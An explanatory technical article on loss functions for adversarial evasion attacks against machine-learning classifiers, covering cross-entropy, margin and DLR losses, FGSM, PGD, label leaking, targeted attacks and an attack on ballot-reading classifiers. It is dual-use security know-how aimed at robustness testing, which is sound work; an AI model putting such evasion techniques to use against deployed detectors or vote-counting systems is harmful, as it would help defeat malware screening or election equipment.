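# Loss functions for evasion attacks: classification terms, distance penalties, and losses for time series and other non-image data

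## What an evasion attack optimises

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained machine-learning model answers wrongly. For example, a malware author might pad a malicious PDF until a detector passes it as harmless, or a researcher might alter a photograph's pixels imperceptibly so that an image classifier labels it an ostrich. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and is intended to inform later standards for assessing the security of AI systems.

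Random changes to an input seldom cause a wrong answer, so the attacker looks for a change that minimises an attack loss, a number computed for each candidate change. One part of this loss, the classification term, falls as the model's output moves towards a wrong answer. The attacker also controls the size of the change, either by adding a distance penalty to the classification term or by setting a hard limit.

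### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so it predicts the first class. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a given class, which here is 0.41 for the first class and 2.41 for the third. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy of the correct class, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

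Both jobs use gradients. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss $L$ changes when each number in the input rises a little. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes the whole input gradient in one backward pass through the network.

Some papers have the attacker maximise the training loss and others have the attacker minimise a separate loss, which causes needless confusion about signs. From here on, the attacker always minimises. The attacker minimises the negative cross-entropy of the true class $y$ to push the model away from it, or the ordinary cross-entropy of a chosen wrong class $t$ to pull the model towards it. Suppose the first class is true and an attack moves the logits above from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1.5, 0). The cross-entropy of the true class rises from 0.41 to 1.10, so the attack loss falls from −0.41 to −1.10, and the predicted class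 changes from the first to the second.

### Measuring the change

The perturbation $\delta$ is the list of numbers that the attacker adds to the input $x$, so the model receives $x + \delta$. Most attacks measure $\delta$ with one of four distances from the $L_p$ family, whose general formula is $\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. Here are all four distances for two short perturbations.

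| Distance | What it measures | $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ | $\delta = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | how many numbers changed | 2 | 4 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| $L_2$ | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two are equally large in $L_2$, but the first is smaller in $L_0$ and the second is smaller in $L_\infty$. The choice of distance therefore affects the kind of change an attack makes, as well as limiting its size. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) explain in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that minimising $L_0$ favours a few changes of any magnitude, while minimising $L_\infty$ favours small changes spread across all features. They also point out that for yes-or-no features, $L_1$ gives the same information as $L_0$, and the smallest successful change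 in $L_\infty$ is always 1, so measuring it gives the tester no information.

Which distance is right depends on what a change costs the attacker. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, give the example of a spammer who can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. For images the cost is visibility, and $L_p$ distances are a rough stand-in for it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three of them and concede that none is a perfect measure of what people see. (On time series the stand-in is worse.)

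### Two goals and three ways to combine them

The attacker wants a wrong answer and a small change to the input, and these goals conflict. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write the problem as minimising both the classification term and the perturbation size $\|\delta\|_p$, with $x + \delta$ confined to the range of valid inputs. A perturbation of zero has the smallest possible size but leaves the model's output unchanged. Causing a confident error usually takes a larger perturbation.

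A toy detector computes a score $g$ from two features of a file and flags the file when $g$ is above zero. The attacker's file scores 0.6, and the gradient of $g$ is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5. A step of $L_2$ length $r$ directly against the gradient therefore lowers the score by $5r$. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, describe the three standard ways to trade off a lower score against a smaller change, and each can be solved exactly for this detector.

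The minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the model being wrong on } x+\delta$$

For the toy detector that distance is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, which puts the file right on the boundary.

The fixed-budget attack sets a largest allowed distance $\varepsilon$, the budget, and looks for the worst the model can do within it:

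$$\min_\delta L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

With $L = g$ and a budget of 0.2, the score drops to −0.4. Biggio and colleagues had a good reason to prefer this form for security work. A detector's operator can catch a file that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly, so an attacker with budget left should use it to push the score further past the boundary.

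The third way is a weighted sum, with a penalty weight $c$ on the classification term:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(x+\delta)$$

The square is a common choice for $L_2$. In the toy example, the best $\delta$ has length $2.5c$ and leaves a score of $0.6 - 12.5c$. At $c = 0.04$ the score is 0.1 and the detector still flags the file. At $c = 0.048$ the score reaches zero with a change of 0.12, which matches the minimum-distance answer. At $c = 0.06$ the change grows to 0.15 and the score falls to −0.15. Because the detector is linear, the three forms give the same perturbation with matching settings. On a real network, an optimiser can get stuck, and the three forms can lead to different perturbations.

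The minimum-distance form is the most natural statement of the problem and the hardest to solve directly. A label stays constant across whole regions of inputs and then jumps, so the requirement that the model be wrong supplies no gradient to follow. For some models the difficulty is provable. Kantchelian and colleagues show that for ensembles of decision trees, merely finding any input that receives a given label is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. (They then solve practical cases exactly, with an integer-programming solver.)

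Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, got around this by swapping the first form for the third. They wanted the smallest perturbation $r$ that would make an image classifier choose a given label $l$. They dropped the condition on the label and put a loss in its place:

$$\min_r\; c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to } x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

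The loss is smooth enough for a standard optimiser, and they used L-BFGS. They solved the problem for a series of values of $c$, checking each time whether the classifier now chose $l$. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but with a neural network it is not, so the result is an approximation.

Szegedy and colleagues put the weight $c$ on the distance and describe a search for the smallest $c$ that works. This seems backwards, because a smaller $c$ penalises distance less and lets the change grow. Carlini and Wagner moved $c$ to the classification term, as in the toy example, and with $c$ there, it makes sense to look for the smallest value that works.

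The swap worked well enough to start a field of research. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still received the right label. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and the attack gets that direction from the loss.

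### One step, or many: FGSM and PGD

Running L-BFGS for every image was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an attacker who minimises $L$, the rule is

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x)\right)$$

Every number in the input moves by $\varepsilon$, the most an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ allows, in whichever direction lowers the loss. On the toy detector with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both features drop by 0.1 and the score goes from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

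Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny input changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, weights around 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output moves by 1 even though no input moves by more than 0.01. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, one FGSM step is the exact worst case within the budget. For a deep network, it only approximates the worst case, but it was still effective in 2014. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on digits, it gave a 99.9% error rate on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network.

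Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_k)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For an $L_\infty$ budget that just means clipping. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, three steps in the same direction would move a pixel by 0.12, and the projection cuts that to 0.1. A second clip keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues had already used a gradient step followed by projection against PDF detectors; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the sign version the standard tool for images. (They write it with a plus sign, since their attacker maximises the training loss.)

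Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD converges to poor solutions. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack limited to gradients would do much better. But every run used cross-entropy, so the results indicate how well PGD optimises that loss. They don't show whether a different loss would have found errors that cross-entropy missed.

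### Who runs these attacks, and with what access

Most published attacks come from testers, who usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Suppose the smallest successful changes for five inputs are 0 (the model was already wrong), 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30. At a budget of zero, robust accuracy is 80%, the same as ordinary accuracy. At a budget of 0.05, the model misclassifies three of the five inputs and robust accuracy is 40%. One run of a minimum-distance attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack targets a single budget.

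A weak attack makes a model's robust accuracy look higher than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attack implementations on a scale where 100% means that an attack always matched the smallest change found by any of them. The PGD variant APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on the same image dataset. They attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. These gaps are a concern because the European AI Act introduces robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which will have to be tested.

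Defenders run the same attacks during training. Mądry and colleagues write their goal as a nested problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} \text{CE}(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, CE is cross-entropy and $\delta$ stays within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's minimisation with its sign flipped. In practice the defender attacks each batch of inputs and then trains on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues cut their network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Mądry and colleagues, training against the stronger PGD, kept 46% accuracy on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried in 2017.

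Spammers and malware authors were evading classifiers before anyone wrote down a loss function for it. Treating evasion as an optimisation problem showed how small a change they might need. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords to a malicious PDF could get it past a linear detector.

FGSM and PGD as written need white-box access, which means the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and so can compute the input gradient. Real adversaries often lack this access, but testers assume it because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one. An attacker without gradients can use largely the same losses but has to minimise them differently. As Chen and Liu explain, an attacker who sees the model's output probabilities can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, then use the estimate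 in the penalised or the fixed-budget form, with log-probabilities in place of the hidden logits. Even an attacker who sees only the top label can do this, but needs more queries.

Alternatively, the attacker can train a copy of the detector, called a surrogate, and attack that. Biggio and colleagues had their attacker gather similar data, label it by querying the target where possible, train the surrogate on it and run the gradient attack against the surrogate. A surrogate is least reliable where it had little training data, and plain gradient descent can end in those regions, where the score is meaningless. So they added a term to the loss that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. With this term, the attacker has to change the file more, but the real detector is more likely to make the same mistake as the surrogate.

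## Whose label the loss refers to

An attack loss needs a reference, which is an answer to push the model away from or pull it towards. Published attacks use five kinds of reference. In the table, $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for the input $x$, and $\hat y$ is the class it predicts for the clean input. CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are.

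| Reference | Attack loss to minimise | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| True label $y$ | $-\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ y)$ | the right answer |
| Model's own prediction $\hat y$ | $-\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ \hat y)$ | the model's output |
| Chosen target $t$ | $\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ t)$ | which wrong answer to aim for |
| Least likely class $y_{LL} = \arg\min_i p_i(x)$ | $\text{CE}(x+\delta,\ y_{LL})$ | the model's output |
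| Whole clean output $p(x)$ | $-\text{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)$ | the model's output |

### The true label and the model's own prediction

The first two losses differ only on inputs that the model already gets wrong, because $\hat y = y$ whenever it is right. For example, if the logits are again (2, 1, 0) but the second class is the true one, an attack on the true label pushes the second class further down, and the answer stays wrong. An attack on the predicted label pushes the first class down instead, which may well correct the mistake because the second class has the next-highest logit.

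On unlabelled data the reference has to come from the model, as either its predicted class or its whole output. A tester could also aim for a fixed target, but without labels could not know that the target is wrong. Sometimes the prediction is the better reference even when labels exist. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) looks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. The method computes a perturbation for one image against the model's own prediction, adds it to other images, and counts how many predictions change, whether or not they were right to begin with. On pictures of clothing, this "fool rate" was 8% for a clean convolutional network and between 30% and 81% for four backdoored ones.

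Whether the loss uses true or predicted labels makes a large difference to robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attack flips 600 of those 800. An attacker who wants errors leaves the 200 originally misclassified inputs alone, so the model gets 200 of the 1,000 right and robust accuracy is 20%. Now suppose the tester uses predicted labels and attacks all 1,000 inputs. The attack still flips 600 of the 800, but it also changes the predictions for the 200 misclassified inputs, and 90 of those become correct. The tester counts 290 correct answers, or 29%.

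| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often is the model right if the attacker may alter each input or leave it alone? | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| How often is it right if an attacker without labels alters every input? | 290 / 1,000 = 29% |
| What share of its correct answers can the attacker spoil? | 600 / 800 = 75% |
| How often does its prediction change, if 100 more inputs move from one wrong class to another? | 790 / 1,000 = 79% |

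Only the first figure is robust accuracy, so a tester who reports 29% as robust accuracy overstates it by nine points. A tester can avoid this mistake by first running the model on the clean inputs, counting its errors as failures, and attacking only the rest. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial input only for points that the model classifies correctly. On those points the true and predicted labels are the same, so the loss can use either one.

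Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) express the same breakdown as a formula in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Robust error is the natural error (the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong) plus the boundary error (the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary to be pushed across it within the budget). In the example, robust error is 20% + 60% = 80%, assuming the attack found every vulnerable input.

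### Label leaking

The true label can also cause trouble on inputs that the model would get right. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced half of each training batch with attacked images. When they used FGSM with the true label for both training and testing, with $\varepsilon = 8$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on attacked ones. The attack therefore turned at least 6,050 wrong predictions into right ones on the 50,000 validation images. When they instead trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, accuracy fell, as one would expect, from 77.3% on clean images to 73.4% on attacked ones.

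They call the effect label leaking. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, in a direction it computes from the true label. During training the network sees many images with such a pattern, each paired with the label that produced it, and it can learn to infer the label from the pattern. At test time the pattern then helps the network classify images that would otherwise confuse it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but wrongly after a corresponding attack that did not.

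Leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attack caused far more errors than it prevented, so accuracy under attack still looked plausible.

For one-step tests they recommend replacing the true label with the model's prediction or with its full output on the clean input. This may not remove the problem entirely. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to true labels. It attributes this to training on one-step examples, which bends the loss surface around each input so that a small step in the supposedly harmful direction lowers the training loss. Both explanations could be true.

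The predicted label also worked poorly for training. At $\varepsilon = 2$, a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks against its own predictions had 43.2% accuracy under FGSM, barely above the 40.7% of an ordinary network. Training on attacks aimed at the least likely class gave 72.9%.

Multi-step attacks don't seem to suffer from label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues found that it disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because many small steps give a more varied and less predictable result than one large step. But a one-step test can badly overstate robustness even without label leaking. A network trained on single steps towards the least likely class kept 73.9% accuracy under that same attack at $\varepsilon = 16$, but only 1.5% when the attack took many steps. So the true label is fine for PGD, but one-step tests are unreliable. If accuracy under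 a true-label attack ever exceeds clean accuracy, the attack is faulty, since leaving the input unchanged would have given lower accuracy.

### The whole clean output

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, wanted to train on unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. They compare the model's output on the attacked input with its entire output on the clean input, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

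$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the clean output and $q$ the attacked one. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If an attack moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1.5, 0), the probabilities go from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.331, 0.547, 0.122) and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.24. The attacker maximises the divergence by minimising its negative.

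The gradient of the divergence with respect to the attacked logits is $p - q$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$ because $p$ and $q$ are equal there. The clean input is a minimum, since the divergence is zero there and can't be negative. A PGD attack on the divergence that starts from the clean input therefore takes the sign of a zero gradient and never moves, so the model appears perfectly robust. Cross-entropy does give a nonzero gradient at the clean input. For the same clean logits, with the first class as the true label, the gradient of $-\text{CE}$ is (0.335, −0.245, −0.090).

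The cure is to start slightly off the clean input. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then run PGD as usual. Miyato and colleagues use the shape of the bowl. Near the clean input the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where the matrix $H$ holds its second derivatives, and it grows fastest along the direction in which the bowl curves most. They find that direction by power iteration:

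1. Pick a random unit vector $d$.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at a tiny displacement along $d$. This is proportional to $Hd$.
3. Rescale the result to unit length and use it as the new $d$. Repeat if needed, then stretch $d$ to the budget.

Suppose the curvature is 9 along the first feature and 1 along the second, and the random start is (0.6, 0.8), which is 53 degrees away from the steepest direction. Multiplying by $H$ gives (5.4, 0.8), which is 8 degrees away. One iteration was enough in the experiments. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and the rest unlabelled, the same network misclassified 14.87% of clean test images after training with these perturbations, compared with 18.56% after training with random ones.

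An attack from a random start can still move away from the decision boundary. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that for a two-class linear model the divergence has two peaks within the budget, one towards the boundary and one directly away from it. For small budgets the peak towards the boundary is higher, but gradient steps climb whichever peak is on the same side as the starting point. For example, if the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, shifting the log-odds by 1 towards the boundary lowers that probability to 0.77 and gives a divergence of 0.059. The same shift in the other direction raises the probability to 0.96 and gives a divergence of 0.035, so the divergence increases even though the model becomes more confident in its original answer. A tester who uses this loss should therefore run several restarts and judge the attack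 by the number of wrong answers rather than by the divergence.

Zhang and colleagues built the divergence into TRADES, a method of adversarial training whose goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_\delta \text{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Only the first term uses the label. It rewards accuracy on clean inputs, while the second term rewards a steady output, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.031$, the network trained with this loss had 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on clean inputs (84.92% compared with 87.30%).

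The second term of the TRADES loss compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the clean input, not with the true label, so it also makes wrong predictions more stable. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a weakness of TRADES and notes that a later method, MART, adds a separate term for misclassified inputs. According to *THAT* (2021), when there are many classes, most of the TRADES divergence comes from classes with almost no probability, which don't matter in practice. An attacker could then raise the loss without bringing any other class closer to being predicted.

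### One target, or every target in turn

The success rate of a targeted attack is a narrower measure than that of an untargeted one, because only one wrong class counts. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) scores targeted attacks by how often the model gives the target class, chosen at random for each image, and untargeted attacks by the accuracy that remains. On the paper's standard CIFAR-10 network, targeted FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reached its target for 44.5% of images. Untargeted FGSM at the same budget left only 19.3% accuracy, so the targeted success rate alone would make the model look much safer than it is.

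The least likely class is the most extreme target and can be surprisingly effective. On an ordinary ImageNet network at $\varepsilon = 16$, Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 25.9% when the loss used the true label and to 0.7% when it used the least likely class. This is plausibly because the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes when the model gives the reference class a probability near 1, which can happen with the true class but hardly with the least likely one. The evidence for single-step attacks is mixed. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) found FGSM stronger with the true label than with the least likely or a random class, while Kurakin and colleagues' ordinary networks were slightly less accurate against the least likely class. The least likely class is a bad choice for attacks through a surrogate, because only 13% of the multi-step examples made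 with it that fooled one network also fooled a second network of the same design, compared with 46% for the true label.

Any wrong answer counts against robust accuracy, so an attacker can try every wrong class as a target. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It runs PGD once for each wrong class $t$, minimising $z_y - z_t$, and succeeds if any run produces an error. The usual untargeted attack instead minimises the margin, $z_y$ minus the largest other logit, so each step targets the wrong class that currently has the largest logit.

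Chasing the closest rival can fail even on a linear model. Suppose the input is a single number, $\delta$ may range from −1 to 1, and the true class leads its two rivals by

$$z_0 - z_1 = 0.5 - 0.3\delta, \qquad z_0 - z_2 = 0.5 + 0.8\delta$$

From any positive start, class 1 is the closest rival, so the untargeted attack increases $\delta$ to 1 and gets stuck there, with the true class still ahead by 0.2. From a negative start, it decreases $\delta$ to −1, where class 2 wins by 0.3. Half of all random starts fail, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time, whereas two targeted runs, one per rival, always succeed. Gowal and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is linear within the budget and has $C$ classes, $C - 1$ targeted runs find the worst case. In their simulations of random linear models, the untargeted attack did worst when only one or a few wrong classes were within reach.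 Good classifiers typically have few wrong classes within reach, so this weakness matters more as defences improve.

The gain was smaller on real networks, which are not linear. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations, 180,000 per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Network under attack | Accuracy left by untargeted PGD | Accuracy left by MultiTargeted |
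|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The digit network behaves much less linearly around its inputs, so more random starts with a single loss were a better use of computation there. On CIFAR-10, extra restarts soon stopped helping the untargeted attack, and one run per target lowered accuracy more than hundreds of untargeted restarts. The choice of attack also changed a comparison between two defended ImageNet networks, which differed in robustness under untargeted PGD but not under MultiTargeted.

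Attacking every wrong class separately takes much more computation. At 100 steps per run, one untargeted run takes 100 gradient computations, while trying every target takes 900 with ten classes and 99,900 with a thousand. Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the wrong classes with the highest logits, and they found that even two targets were enough to beat untargeted PGD on most of their networks. Croce and Hein used nine targets for the targeted attacks in AutoAttack, their tuning-free package of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

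The highest-scoring wrong class is not always the easiest to reach, though. A class that trails the correct one by 2 and gains 10 per unit of input change needs a change of 0.2, while a class that trails by 1 and gains 2 per unit needs 0.5. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) picks its targets by assuming that networks are almost linear over medium distances. It reports breaking every image that AutoAttack broke, plus several more, at five times the speed on ImageNet. For a model with many classes, a tester can therefore get most of the benefit of trying every target by trying a short, well-chosen list.

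## Choosing the classification term

After choosing a label, the attacker needs a formula for the classification term. Early attacks reused the cross-entropy loss from training. It works on many networks but fails badly on a few, and most alternatives are attempts to fix these failures.

Suppose a network given a picture of a cat outputs logits of 20 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for ship. The table shows each loss for this picture, in the form that the attacker minimises. $y$ is the true class, $t$ is a target, and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits in descending order. The gradients are with respect to the cat, dog and ship logits, computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

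| Loss | Formula | Value | Gradient | Value with logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\log p_y$ | 0 (exactly: −3 × 10⁻⁹) | (0, −2 × 10⁻⁹, −8 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 0 |
| Margin | $z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$ | 20 | (1, −1, 0) | 200 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | $\dfrac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$ | 0.95 | (0.002, −0.048, 0.045) | 0.95 |
| Rescaled cross-entropy (MIFPE) | $\log p_y$ after dividing all logits by $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | −0.54 | (0.021, −0.011, −0.010) | −0.54 |
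| Minimal difference, with ship as target | $\sum_i \max(0,\ z_i - z_t)$ | 22 | (1, 1, −2) | 220 |

### Cross-entropy and rounding

The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the logits is $1 - p_y$ for the true class and $-p_i$ for every other class $i$. A step against this gradient lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, with a larger increase for the more likely class.

For the cat picture, the exact gradient is (2.8, −2.1, −0.8) × 10⁻⁹. Its small size is harmless in itself because PGD's sign step ignores magnitude, but the subtraction $1 - p_y$ causes a problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the cat probability rounds to exactly 1 and the cat component of the gradient becomes 0. The attacker still has a gradient, but it no longer includes the cat logit.

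This can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the cat logit by 3 per unit and the dog logit by 1, and doesn't change the ship logit. The attacker should darken the pixel, which cuts cat's lead over dog by 2 per unit. But the computed gradient contains only the dog term, so PGD brightens the pixel, which increases cat's lead.

Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the dog probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability rounds to zero, every component of the gradient is zero, and PGD can't move. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu put the threshold for this failure at a gap of about 103 between the two largest logits. The threshold is about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 744 in 64-bit.

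Most defended networks stay well below that. Among three defended networks that Yu and Xu tested on CIFAR-10, the gaps were below 1 for one and at most 10 for the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues, but they ran into the thousands for a defence called neural level sets. That last network showed a kind of false robustness that researchers call gradient masking. It seemed to keep 79.12% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but the same attack with the margin loss left only 40.07%.

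### The margin loss

Carlini and Wagner, who picked their loss from seven candidates, left out the softmax and used the raw logits. The attacker minimises the true class's lead over its closest rival, so the gradient is 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 0 for ship, however large the logits are. The value drops below zero exactly when the model is wrong. (Their own version stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen amount, which saves the attacker from pursuing confidence it doesn't need.)

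The margin grows with the logits, from 20 to 200 in the example. This does not affect a sign step. But in the weighted sum $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L$, $c$ multiplies the margin, so making the logits ten times larger has the same effect as making $c$ ten times larger, and distance counts for a tenth as much relative to the margin. A value of $c$ that suits one network can therefore be much too large or too small for another.

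The margin loss also chases only the closest rival at each step, the weakness that MultiTargeted avoids.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that the loss would not depend on the logits' scale. For the cat picture, the ratio is 20/21, and multiplying every logit by 10 gives 200/210, which is the same number. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 for any input that the model still classifies correctly.

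The division has a drawback. For the cat picture, the gradient of the ratio with respect to the cat, dog and ship logits is (1, −21, 20) divided by 441. The cat logit hardly counts, and the attacker can lower the ratio almost as much by pushing ship down as by pulling dog up. But pushing ship down brings the network no closer to a mistake. If the ship logit fell from −1 to −20, the ratio would drop from 0.95 to 0.5 while cat stayed 20 ahead of dog. This may be one reason why DLR often does slightly worse than the plain margin on networks with ordinary logits.

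The ratio also needs at least three classes, since with two there is no third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead doesn't help, because the ratio is then 1 for every correctly classified input and its gradient is zero. The targeted version of DLR divides by $z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})$, so it needs at least four classes.

### Two classes: reading ballots

Many security decisions have only two classes, such as malware or not, and the worst failure of cross-entropy can occur in two-class networks even when they have no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned US ballot is marked or blank. They considered an attacker at a ballot printer who adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble to make the counting machine read it as a vote. They tested common network designs, not the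 software of any actual machine.

One study ran 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked for gradients that were exactly zero. With a ResNet-20 (a small convolutional network) trained on plain bubbles, all 1,000 images gave a zero gradient at the first step. With a three-layer convolutional network, this happened for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear model had no such cases.

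One of their images had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of 97.8 is slightly below Yu and Xu's threshold of 103, but it gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision, and the result was zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a nonzero gradient. Ordinary training on an easy task had made the network that confident. A random starting point does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero at the next step too.

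Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator of DLR, which turns it back into the margin loss. They then compared it with cross-entropy in APGD, a variant of PGD that sets the step size automatically. They started only from images that the network classified correctly.

| Network (training data) | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (plain bubbles) | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
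| | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
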